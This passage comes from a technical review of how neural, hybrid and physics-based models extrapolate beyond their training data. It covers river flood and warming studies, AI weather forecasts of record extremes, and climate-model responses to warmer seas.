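Suppose the training data cover p from −1 to −0.2, with starting values of x between −1 and 1. In every recording, x returns to 0. On the way, the recordings pass through x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, where the system will settle when p is 0.25. A network that extends the straight line a short distance therefore predicts both new fixed points, even though no recording settles at either. The data don't rule out a sudden change in the equation just beyond p = −0.2, so the forecast relies on the network's tendency to extrapolate smoothly.

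In *Context-Informed Neural ODEs Unexpectedly Identify Broken Symmetries* (2025), Huh, Jeong and Alam report that neural ODEs with no built-in physics identified the new states after such a bifurcation, even though they were trained only on data from before it. The researchers explain this with the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which relates the fixed points inside a region to the flow at its boundary.

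In one dimension, if the flow points inwards at both ends of an interval and away from a fixed point in the middle, it must reverse somewhere on each side, with a stable fixed point at each reversal. A model that has the flow at the ends right and correctly predicts that the middle becomes unstable must therefore predict the new stable states too. For the same reason, a model that wrongly makes the middle unstable will predict stable states that don't exist. Huh and colleagues derive conditions for both outcomes.

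Van Tegelen and colleagues' third test shows more clearly what the training data must contain. They simulated predators and prey, with people harvesting the prey at a rate set by α. The populations coexist steadily when α is between 0.6 and 0.67, and they cycle when α is between 0.67 and about 0.71. Above that, both die out. They trained five networks, each from a different random start, on data from each of three ranges of α.

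All five networks forecast the collapse when trained on data from both the steady and the cycling regimes, but only some did when trained on data from the cycling regime alone. When trained on data from the steady regime alone, the networks forecast the cycles but not the collapse.

The collapse happens when the growing cycle reaches fixed points with prey but no predators. Data from populations that settle into steady coexistence contain too little information about that part of the state space. The training loss for the networks in this test also included a physical constraint, which penalised any flow across the lines where one species is absent, since animals can't appear from nothing. Van Tegelen and colleagues found that this penalty improved forecasts beyond the training range.

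Even the successful networks missed one attractor, extinction. Near extinction, the prey population changes at a rate of (3 − 5α)x, which is negative whenever α is above 0.6, so extinction was already a stable state throughout the training range, alongside coexistence or cycling. None of the training data ended in extinction. Göring and colleagues describe this failure. A model like this could forecast roughly how much harvesting would cause a collapse and still wrongly predict that the populations would recover from a large shock at the current level of harvesting.

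## How did river models do on floods and warming beyond their data?

Most of the tests so far used simulated systems, whose equations the researchers had written. Nobody has the exact equation for a river, but hydrologists have decades of daily records, so they can withhold the largest floods or the warmest years from training and check how well different models predict the withheld data.

These tests usually compare an LSTM, whose predictions have a fixed upper limit, with HBV and with a hybrid of the two. HBV is a *bucket model*, a small set of water-balance equations that Swedish hydrologists developed in the 1970s.

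### Buckets of water

HBV treats a catchment as a few connected stores of water. On cold days, precipitation collects in a snow store. The snow melts at a rate proportional to how far the air temperature is above a threshold. Rain and meltwater then enter the soil. If the soil holds M millimetres of water and has room for F, a fraction (M/F)^β of the incoming water passes through to the groundwater, so wet soil lets more through than dry soil. Some of the rest evaporates. Each groundwater store follows

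dS/dt = inflow − kS

where S is the water in the store and k sets how quickly it drains towards the river. A last step spreads the flow over several days to allow for travel time. HBV conserves mass, so all the water that enters must stay in a store, evaporate or reach the river.

Hydrologists normally *calibrate* HBV for one river at a time, adjusting about a dozen parameters until the predicted flow matches the record. In the hybrid, as in the Swiss one, an LSTM sets the parameters instead, based on the weather and catchment properties such as soil and vegetation. It does this for 16 copies of HBV, which represent different parts of the catchment. Each copy has 13 parameters, two of which change from day to day. Two more parameters control the travel time, so the LSTM outputs 210 in all. Rain again goes directly into HBV, so the predicted flow has no upper limit.

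### Floods beyond a river's own record

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, compared the three models on 531 catchments in the United States. For each catchment they estimated the *5-year flood*, the flow with a one in five chance of being exceeded in any year. They trained the models only on years when the flow stayed below this level and tested them on years when it went above. Because the LSTM reads 365 days of weather at a time, they left out a year between training and test periods. This gave 9,489 years of training data and 3,429 years of test data.

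They scored the models with the *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency* (NSE), the measure behind the Swiss scores earlier:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

The median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. Because the score uses squared errors, 0.75 means the model's typical error is half as large as the river's typical departure from its average flow. The typical error is 54 percent as large at a score of 0.71 and 60 percent at 0.64.

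Most days in a flood year are ordinary, so these scores are a poor measure of accuracy during floods. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also measured the percentage error at 17,580 peaks. For peaks between the 5-year and the 25-year flood, the LSTM was slightly more accurate than the other models. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid differed less from each other than copies of the same model did when trained from different random weights. When the two were compared from matching random starts in those rarer classes, the hybrid had the lower median error seven times and the LSTM three times. For floods expected less than once in a century, all three models had errors close to 60 percent, equivalent to predicting, say, 40 mm on a day when 100 mm flowed.

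So the water balance did not clearly improve accuracy on floods outside the training range. I think this is partly because the test defines that range by the 5-year flood, which differs for every river, while a single LSTM was trained on all 531 rivers. A flow that is unprecedented for a dry catchment may be routine in a wet one, so the LSTM's training data often included flows of that size from other rivers. HBV was calibrated on each river alone, without those examples.

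The LSTM's upper limit mattered for floods that would be extreme on any river. It never predicted more than 78.9 mm a day, and the theoretical limit from its weights was 83.9. In a group of very wet catchments in the Pacific Northwest, the hybrid was more accurate than the LSTM on the rarest floods. Of the ten catchments there with the highest errors, seven had floods above the LSTM's limit. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that withholding the large floods from training made this problem worse than it would be in practice, since a real forecaster would train on all the available data. But engineers designing a dam for the 1,000-year flood still need predictions beyond anything on record.

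### Two failures that came from the structure

The hybrid had no ceiling but still underestimated the largest floods. In some dry catchments, rain from short, violent storms runs straight off the surface into the river. HBV cannot represent this because all its water has to pass through a store that drains gradually.

If 200 mm of rain falls evenly over one day into a store with k = 0.3 per day, only 27 mm drains out that day. The outflow peaks at 45 mm the next day, then declines. But if the ground is too hard to absorb the rain, most of the 200 mm could reach the real river on the first day. The equation's outflow would still be proportional to the rain, however heavy, but it would be too small on that first day.

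Acuña Espinoza and colleagues show that the models predicted far too little flow for two of the largest floods in the data, even though at least as much rain fell as ran off. The hybrid can partly compensate by changing its parameter β from day to day, but β reached the end of its permitted range during intense storms. The plain LSTM did better than the hybrid across the dry middle of the country. A direct path for surface runoff might fix this.

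In two other large floods, both in Oregon, more water ran down the river than was recorded as rain. Rain gauges cover only a few points in a catchment, and estimates for the whole area tend to be further off in extreme storms. Suppose 150 mm of rain falls, 100 mm is recorded, and 120 mm reaches the river. A model that conserves mass can send at most 100 mm down the river, plus any water already in its stores. An LSTM can learn that recorded rain in a region is usually too low and predict 120 mm.

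Snow that fell weeks earlier may also have melted and fed the Oregon floods, and it would not count as rain during the storm. In that case, the error came from HBV's snow store, which should have released the water but didn't.

Mass is conserved in the real catchment, but not necessarily in the rain and flow records that the model has to reconcile.

### The cost of conserving mass

HBV combines conservation of mass with many other assumptions, so we can't tell from its errors what conservation alone does. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, isolated the effect of conservation with a *mass-conserving LSTM*. Its memory cells hold millimetres of water instead of abstract numbers. One set of gates divides each day's rain among the cells in fractions that add up to 1, and another moves water between cells without creating or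 destroying any. A "trash cell" collects water that never reaches the river, such as evaporation. An output gate releases a share of each cell's water without passing it through a tanh, so this design has no fixed ceiling on outflow either.

Frame and colleagues expected the constraint to help with unseen floods, because an ordinary LSTM can discard surplus rain while the constrained one has to store or release it. They tested this on 498 US catchments, again training on years up to the 5-year flood and testing on years above it. The median NSE was 0.81 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.77 for the constrained one. The ordinary LSTM underestimated the highest 2 percent of flows by 17 percent, and the constrained one by 24 percent. When they split the data by date instead, so that training included large floods, the two scored almost the same, 0.71 and 0.72. The constraint therefore reduced accuracy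 mainly in the extrapolation test.

The constrained network still did far better than the Sacramento model, a traditional bucket model that scored 0.66 on the same flood years. This result goes against a common belief among hydrologists that models based on physical understanding are safer outside their data. Frame and colleagues trace the belief to early experiments with small networks.

They argue that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. This is right, but it slightly understates the value of constraints, which can also rule out functions that fit the training data but predict poorly elsewhere. In this case, the constraint seems to have excluded some of the better functions.

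Errors in the rainfall data are an obvious suspect. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, trained the same kinds of model on two rainfall datasets that disagree. One of them, Daymet, probably overestimates rain in the eastern United States. The median NSE over ordinary test years was:

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
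|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Both networks did better with Daymet despite its bias, so they had learned to correct for it. The Sacramento model did worse. With Daymet, conservation accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model, and Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation explains only a small fraction of the LSTM's advantage.

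Their own measurements of how much information each model's predictions carry about the observed flow leave some room for doubt. With Daymet, the LSTM scored 0.40, the constrained version 0.37 and the Sacramento model 0.33, so conservation accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. The test was also easy for the constrained network, which can send surplus water to the trash cell if the records show too much rain. If they show too little, as perhaps in Oregon, it cannot make up the missing water.

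Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest a possible remedy: let the network multiply the recorded rain by a learned factor before the rain enters the buckets. Mass would still be conserved inside the model, and the network could correct the rain measurement, which is where the error is.

### Hybrids that keep the ceiling

A hybrid can also put the network last. In the preprint *Beyond Observed Extremes*, Guan, Shan and colleagues (2025) calibrated three bucket models (HBV, SIMHYD and GR4J) for each of 416 catchments in Central Europe. They then gave each model's daily estimates of snow, soil water and groundwater to an LSTM as extra inputs alongside the weather. The training data excluded every year with a flood above the 10-year level. The table gives the median error in flood peak height.

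| Model | Floods below the 10-year level | Larger, unseen floods |
|---|---|---|
| HBV | −51% | −66% |
| SIMHYD | −53% | −69% |
| GR4J | −41% | −54% |
| LSTM | −43% | −60% |
| LSTM with HBV's stores as inputs | −36% | −55% |
| LSTM with SIMHYD's stores as inputs | −37% | −56% |
| LSTM with GR4J's stores as inputs | −36% | −56% |

On the smaller floods, every hybrid was more accurate than both the LSTM and its own bucket model. On the unseen floods, GR4J alone did about as well as any hybrid. The hybrids' advantage over the bucket models shrank rapidly once a flood was more than twice the largest in training, and the hybrids' predictions rarely exceeded that training maximum.

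One would expect this from the design. The bucket model's stores can be fuller than ever before, but their levels pass through an LSTM's bounded units before becoming a prediction. Each LSTM was also trained on only one river, so it couldn't learn from large floods in wetter catchments as the American networks could.

Guan and colleagues attribute the limit to bounded activations and to how they scaled the data, but they tested neither explanation. A referee wrote in *Review of "Beyond Observed Extremes"* that the paper raises many hypotheses about extrapolation and leaves them "uninvestigated and unanswered". Guan and colleagues do propose a suitable test that uses artificial storms of increasing size, much like the one Baste and colleagues ran in Switzerland.

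### A warmer climate

Floods are rare, but warming changes conditions every day, including how much snow falls and how much water evaporates. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained models on records from 1960 to 1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps. They tested the models on 2000 to 2023, when the typical catchment was 1.4 °C warmer, and separately on each catchment's five warmest years, which were 2.0 °C warmer.

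Their main measure was the *Kling–Gupta efficiency* (KGE):

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (v − 1)² + (m − 1)²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, v is the ratio of their standard deviations, and m is the ratio of their averages. All three are 1 for a perfect prediction. A prediction with a correlation of 0.9, a standard deviation 10 percent too low and an average 6 percent too low scores about 0.85.

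| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HBV, parameters from similar rivers | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| HBV, calibrated on the river itself | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The models in the first three rows never trained on the river they predicted, so the later scores reflect both a new place and a new climate.

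The hybrid had a smaller generalisation gap than the LSTM. In the median catchment, its score fell by 0.02 between the cold and the warm period, while the LSTM's fell by 0.05. HBV with borrowed parameters also lost only 0.02, but it was the least accurate model in every period. A water manager would care about accuracy in the warm years, when the LSTM and the hybrid were statistically indistinguishable on this measure. On the NSE, the LSTM stayed ahead, with 0.75 against 0.71. The title's claim that hybrids "generalize better" therefore refers to their smaller drop in score, and they started from a lower score than the LSTM.

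HBV calibrated on the river itself lost 0.05, as much as the LSTM, although it uses the same equations as the model in the row above. That figure may overstate the loss, because HBV's score for the cold period comes from the data used to calibrate it. Still, the equations alone did not keep the loss small.

Bohl and colleagues ran the hybrid separately on the two periods, so its network could set new values for the constant parameters from the warmer weather data. This is a legitimate way to use the hybrid, but it means the small gap reflects the network and the buckets together, rather than a fixed equation applied to a new climate.

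People often use these models to project how flow will change, so Bohl and colleagues also compared predicted changes with observed ones. Average flow fell by 4.6 percent between the cold and the warm period. HBV with borrowed parameters predicted a fall of 5.0 percent, the hybrid 7.6 percent and the LSTM 8.5 percent. For the five warmest years, the observed fall was 9.4 percent, while HBV predicted 7.4 percent, the hybrid 10.1 percent and the LSTM 12.6 percent. The LSTM overestimated the fall both times, and the hybrid was clearly better than the LSTM only in the warmest years.

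The hybrid had a stronger advantage on high flows. In the cold period, it underestimated the highest 1 percent of daily flows by 11.8 percent, while the LSTM underestimated them by 8.2 percent. In the five warmest years, the hybrid did better, underestimating them by 10.7 percent compared with 13.8 percent for the LSTM.

These tests involve fairly mild extrapolation. The catchments range from lowlands to high mountains, so for many of the cooler ones, the networks had already trained on rivers in a climate warmer than the test climate. Warming of 4 °C in the lowlands would be a harder test.

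### Snow

In catchments where more than 30 percent of the precipitation falls as snow, the hybrid no longer had a smaller gap. The LSTM, the hybrid and HBV with borrowed parameters lost similar amounts of accuracy with warming, and the LSTM was the most accurate in every period. In the warm period, the LSTM underestimated average flow by 7 percent, compared with 14 percent for the hybrid and 24 percent for HBV.

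HBV and the hybrid both simulate snow storage explicitly, so Bohl and colleagues could compare their simulated snowpacks with snow maps of Switzerland and Austria. The hybrid's snowpack held 24 percent too little water in the cold period and 33 percent in the warmest years, while HBV's shortfall grew from 22 to 37 percent. Both models then released too little water between April and July, when the snow melts.

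One likely cause is again that the records undercount water. Gauges catch only part of the snow that falls, and a model that conserves mass can't add the missing water. Hydrologists often include a snowfall correction factor when they calibrate HBV to a single river, but the factor is hard to transfer to rivers without flow records, so Bohl and colleagues left it out. The melting rule may also contribute, since it uses air temperature alone.

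Evaporation could become a similar problem with stronger warming. Bohl and colleagues cite work by Wi and Steinschneider, who raised the temperature by 4 °C in bucket models that estimate potential evaporation from temperature. These models lost unrealistic amounts of water compared with models that calculate evaporation from the available energy. A temperature-based formula can fit the past well because warm days are usually also sunny, but then dry out the river too much when the air warms and sunshine does not increase.

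## How did weather and climate models do on records and warming?

Physicists know the equations of air flow far better than hydrologists know the equation of any river, and forecasters have solved them on computers for decades. In the past few years, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten those forecasts on average, without using the equations. Record-breaking weather tests whether the networks also forecast well outside their training data.

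### Records in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, took their records from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid cell in each calendar month. Any value beyond these in 2020 counted as a record, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells for several days.

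Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, were tested against HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). On ordinary temperatures, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES at most lead times. On all three kinds of records, HRES had the smallest error at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft limit near its most extreme training value. HRES's error grew only mildly with the margin for heat and wind records and hardly changed for cold ones.

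Scoring models only on record-breaking days can be misleading, because a model that always forecasts extremes would do well on those days and its false alarms on other days would not count against it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had the smaller error, though on far fewer cases.

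HRES has no learned parts, so this test compared a purely physical model with black-box networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hybrids could improve extrapolation, but they did not test one.

### Forecasting an average

The growing errors look like the effect of a ceiling like that of the Swiss LSTMs, but they could have another cause. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 90 percent of the variance in a city's temperature is predictable two days ahead and the rest is chance, with both parts normally distributed. Even a perfect forecast of the average will be 1 degree too low, on average, on days that turn out 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above normal, so the error grows linearly even though the model has no ceiling.

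For this reason, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that HRES and such networks are not directly comparable, since HRES is a single simulation of what might happen.

But averaging can't fully explain HRES's smaller errors. If HRES were a run picked at random from the possible outcomes, its random variation would be unrelated to the chance events that made the real day extreme. It would therefore fall short on record days by the same amount, on average, as a forecast of the mean outcome. HRES can only do better if its information is more accurate or it tends to forecast too many extremes.

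For heat, it has that tendency. In October 2026, Zhang was a co-author of a follow-up, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which counted misses and false alarms in 2022. For heat records, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead, the counts were:

| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one observed |
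|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, so exaggeration explains less there.

When Biegert and colleagues scored only the observed records, HRES generally came out best. When they used a score that also counts false alarms, HRES was the worst at longer lead times. That score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it favours models that rarely forecast extremes. When they recalibrated all the forecasts before scoring them, HRES no longer had a consistent advantage.

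The results also depend on the reference data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. The AI models had smaller errors on temperature records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had smaller errors when the reference was ECMWF's own analysis, which supplies HRES's starting state. The ranking reversed even for heat records that both models had correctly forecast. HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records with either reference, so the evidence that the AI models have a real weakness is stronger for wind.

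### Newer AI forecasts

A fairer test compares models that give probabilities. ECMWF runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting states, and newer AI models also produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues compared how this physical ensemble and two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, forecast heat in 2022.

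Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than all 50 forecasts in the physical ensemble. The share was 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. A simple statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble still did worse than both learned models on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the record fell, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physical ensemble's score by 24 percent, GenCast by 21 percent and the statistical correction by 14 percent.

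These results used ECMWF's analysis as the reference, and only 51 percent of the heat records in ERA5 were also records in that analysis. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI models' advantage on records was inconsistent. The AI models did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10 percent at three days ahead and by 19 percent at three and a half days.

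Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, also on 2022 but against ERA5. All four beat the physical ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. Their advantage on heat grew for thresholds far beyond the old record. Much of that growth came from fewer false alarms, since two days ahead the physical ensemble overestimated the probability of the most extreme heat by a factor of about eight. Only 28 cases (each one grid cell at one time) crossed the highest threshold, so there is little direct evidence on how well any of the models forecasts such heat. Results for wind were mixed, with the smallest AI model doing worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

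Some black-box weather models can therefore forecast beyond local records, at least for temperature. But, as with the American floods, a local record is only mild extrapolation for a network trained on many places, since a temperature new to London may already be in the training data from Madrid.

Wessel and colleagues also tested one hybrid, NeuralGCM, on 2020 temperatures at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres. It beat the physical ensemble for most levels of heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for records. They did not compare it with a black box on the same task. Climate researchers have made that comparison in conditions much further from the training data.

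### A sea two degrees warmer

NeuralGCM combines a *dynamical core*, which solves for the large-scale flow of air, with a network that supplies the effects of clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid. Kochkov and colleagues (2024), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained the network through the solver on short weather forecasts, as one trains a UDE.

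*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) compared NeuralGCM with two models that learn all of the atmosphere's behavior from data. ACE2 predicts the state of the atmosphere in repeated six-hour steps. It has no equations of motion, but its architecture conserves the mass of air and balances the water budget. cBottle generates the state of the atmosphere from the month's sea temperatures, without using the previous state. All three models were trained on ERA5.

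Each model ran for ten years with present-day sea temperatures and for ten more with the whole sea surface 2 °C warmer. Nobody has observed the warmer climate, so the test used a physical climate model, AM4, as the reference and focused on responses that physicists understand well.

| Response to a warmer sea | AM4 (physical) | NeuralGCM (hybrid) | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land warms more than sea | Yes | Yes | No, some land cools | No |
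| Extra warming high above the tropics | Yes | Yes | Much too weak | Much too weak |
| More rain worldwide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increase in extreme tropical rain, per degree | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Planet loses more energy to space | Yes | No output to test | Yes, but too little | No, it gains energy |

Land warms more than sea partly because of how air flows. High in the tropical atmosphere, winds even out the temperature, so the air above land and sea warms by similar amounts. As the climate warms, the moist air over the sea cools less steeply with height than before, while the cooling rate in the drier air over land changes less. With the same warming aloft, the land surface therefore warms more than the sea surface. NeuralGCM's solver contains the equations for these winds, and Zhang and Merlis think this is why it predicted the land warming correctly. ACE2's conservation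 laws were not enough because they fix totals without specifying how air moves.

Rainfall is the exception, because the black-box networks got it roughly right. Warm air can hold more water, and heavy rain in the tropics sets in once a column of air contains about 50 millimetres of it. Both relationships are present in today's weather, so the networks could learn them without having seen a warmer climate. The agreement was partly luck, because two errors offset each other. In a warmer climate, heavy rain should set in at a higher water content. The models generally raised this threshold too little, which increased total rainfall, but they also predicted too little extra rain from the wettest air, which reduced it.

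The worst failure was in radiation. When the sea was warmed everywhere, cBottle's simulated planet absorbed more energy than it lost, which would mean runaway warming if sea temperatures could change in response. When Zhang and Merlis instead warmed only patches of the sea, as an El Niño does, cBottle's response was stable. Its training data included many El Niños but no sea that was warmer everywhere. The published version of NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, does not output radiation at the top of the atmosphere, so its response cannot be checked in the same way.

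NeuralGCM also illustrated the risk in its learned part when its stratosphere, the layer above most weather, cooled far too much in an experiment where carbon dioxide did not change. In the real record, the stratosphere has cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), NeuralGCM has no greenhouse-gas input. Its network could therefore have learned to associate a warm surface with a cold stratosphere, and applied that association in the experiment.

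NeuralGCM's success may have causes other than its dynamical core, since the three models also differ in resolution, network design and training. More importantly, Zhang and Merlis cite work by Clark and colleagues in which ACE2 did produce extra land warming after training on physical simulations of several climates. A black box can therefore get this response right without equations of motion if its training data include warmer climates. But it is then no longer extrapolating, and the data come from a physical model whose equations have to be right in those climates.

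### Four degrees

In early tests of the hybrid model NeuralGCM, Kochkov and colleagues found that its response was reasonable in several respects when the sea was 1 or 2 °C warmer, but did not match expectations at 4 °C. The warmer simulations also drifted instead of settling into a steady climate.

In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) later ran three 36-year NeuralGCM simulations at 2 °C of warming and three at 4 °C. They concluded that the model's global response was broadly similar to that of physical models. At 4 °C, rainfall rose by 4.1 percent per degree, compared with 3.4 percent in seven physical models.

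The two studies disagree less than this suggests. In the later one, NeuralGCM's air near the surface warmed by 0.97 degrees per degree of sea warming in the 2 °C experiment, but by only 0.75 in the 4 °C experiment, where the physical models averaged 1.05. The second two degrees of sea warming therefore warmed NeuralGCM's air by about 1.1 degrees, compared with about 1.9 for the first two. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to NeuralGCM's lack of a land model, but it lacks one in both experiments, so this does not obviously explain why the response per degree fell.

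NeuralGCM also got some regional patterns wrong. For each degree of warming, the southern hemisphere's jet stream shifted 0.38 degrees of latitude towards the pole in the physical models, but 0.64 degrees towards the equator in NeuralGCM.

The later simulations had several advantages. Chen and colleagues used a newer version of NeuralGCM, which includes random variation and was trained on satellite measurements of rain. They also held the average surface pressure constant to keep the model stable, and averaged several runs where earlier studies had used one. Nobody has tested these changes separately, so we don't know which helped.

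### Why coupled hybrids become unstable

NeuralGCM can become unstable even in today's climate. In tests by Kochkov and colleagues, 35 of 37 two-year simulations ran to the end, but only 22 of 37 forty-year simulations did. Zhang and Merlis found that one version became unstable with one set of warmed sea temperatures but not with another. They also found that it became unstable on some types of computer chip.

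The cause is a feedback between the network and the solver. When researchers test a network alone, they give it correct inputs at every step. In a coupled simulation, the network's predicted heating and moistening change the air, which then becomes its next input. Suppose each half-hour step multiplies an error by 1.01. After ten days, or 480 steps, the error is more than a hundred times larger. With a factor of 0.99, it would shrink toward zero. Networks with these two factors could look equally accurate over a single step.

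Once the errors push the simulated atmosphere into conditions outside the training data, the network's predictions usually get worse, so the errors grow faster. A simulation of a warmer climate starts closer to those conditions or already in them. Even if the solver's equations are exactly right, they may not prevent this, because the solver has to move whatever heat and moisture the network supplies.

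In *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024) simulated a planet covered entirely by ocean, using neural networks to supply the effects of convection and radiation. They trained 330 networks for each of four choices of inputs, all on the same climate, then coupled each network to the solver with the sea 4 °C warmer. Most simulations broke down before the end of the first year.

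| Inputs | Simulations that completed a year |
|---|---|
| Temperature, specific humidity and a few surface quantities | 4.5% |
| The same, with relative humidity instead | 13% |
| Relative humidity plus wind, ozone and the sun's angle | 23% |
| Relative humidity plus the previous step's heating and moistening | 14% |

*Specific humidity* is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Air can hold up to about 7 percent more vapour for each degree of warming, so with 4 °C of warming the values can be some 30 percent higher, and many fall outside the training range. *Relative humidity* is the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold. It changes much less as the climate warms, so researchers call it a *climate-invariant* input. Such an input helps only if the modeller knows what stays the same, as with the periodic inputs for the sine.

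Using relative humidity as an input nearly tripled the share of simulations that finished, but only partly solved the problem because temperature was still outside the training range. Adding wind, ozone and sunlight inputs gave the most stable simulations, even though it made the networks less accurate in the warmer climate than relative humidity alone did in tests without the solver. Accuracy on correct inputs therefore did not reliably predict which networks would run stably in a coupled simulation. Lin and colleagues concluded that better inputs help but do not remove the need to train on several climates.

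Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A decadal hybrid GCM simulation using deep-learning-based cloud and convection parameterization*, have since shown that a hybrid can simulate a warmer climate without such training. They trained their network to represent clouds and convection using only present-day climate, with inputs that included incoming sunlight, heat radiated from the surface and the share of land. In a model with real continents, it ran stably for ten years with the sea 4 °C warmer, and matched the detailed simulation it was imitating about as well as in today's climate.

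This result doesn't contradict the stress test, in which some networks also completed the year. Lin and colleagues sampled network designs at random to learn how often they fail, while Han and colleagues developed one design over several studies. Their success shows that a hybrid can extrapolate stably to 4 °C, but not how likely another network is to do so.

Training on several climates is a more direct remedy. *Correcting a coarse-grid climate model in multiple climates by machine learning* ran a detailed physical model with the sea 4 °C cooler, unchanged, 4 °C warmer and 8 °C warmer, then trained networks on all four climates to correct a version of the model with a grid eight times coarser. In simulations lasting just over five years, the corrections reduced errors in the pattern of rainfall over land by 17 to 30 percent, and in land temperature by 20 to 23 percent. Rainfall over the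 ocean did not improve. The gains held in every climate, but the networks had trained on all of them, so the result does not test extrapolation to a new climate. The method also depends on the detailed model simulating clouds correctly in a much warmer world, and no measurements exist to check that.

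## What happens when the built-in mechanism is wrong?

Every hybrid contains an equation that somebody chose, and there are no data outside the training range to check that choice. A Gompertz law fitted to logistic growth predicted a population of about 1,530 instead of 99.6. River models that conserve mass could not make up for rain that the gauges had missed. The effect of such an error on a forecast depends on how the equation is wrong and how the learned part responds.

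### A missing term, a wrong form or a missing variable

An equation with a *missing term* leaves out a process, as the frictionless swing equation leaves out friction. If friction depends only on the swing's speed, a network that takes the speed as input can supply the missing term, and the rest of the equation stays valid.

An equation with a *wrong functional form* includes the process but gives it the wrong shape, like a swing equation that uses θ in place of sin θ. A network can learn the difference between the two at the angles in the data, but it has no data for learning how to cancel the excess pull at larger angles.

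A *missing state variable* is harder to repair. *Latent State Space Extension for Interpretable Hybrid Mechanistic Models* (2023) gives an example with simulated *E. coli*. The bacteria produce acetate, which slows their uptake of sugar, but the simple growth model tracks only the bacteria, the sugar and the oxygen. Bacteria in two tanks can grow at different rates even when all three quantities match, because one tank contains more acetate. A network that receives only those three quantities has to predict the same growth rate for both tanks, so more data can't correct the error. The network also needs information about the past, from which it could estimate how much acetate has built up.

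The problem is milder if the hidden variable changes much faster than the visible ones, because its effects average out. Levine and Stuart (2021) tested this in *A Framework for Machine Learning of Model Error in Dynamical Systems*, using a simulated system with nine slow variables, each coupled to eight fast ones. A correction that used only the slow variables was highly accurate when the hidden fast ones ran 128 times as fast. When they ran only twice as fast, the correction still reproduced the system's long-run statistics, but it improved forecasts of the exact path much less.

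### How a parameter absorbs the error

Statisticians usually separate the sources of error with a formula from Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001):

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x is the input, θ now stands for the model's parameters, and δ is the discrepancy, which varies with the conditions but is not random. A universal differential equation has the same form, except that the sum gives a rate of change and a network computes δ.

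Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple machine that turns effort into work. In the built-in model, output is proportional to effort:

output = θx

The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

output = 0.65x/(1 + x/20)

The true efficiency is 0.65, which is the output per unit of effort when the effort is tiny.

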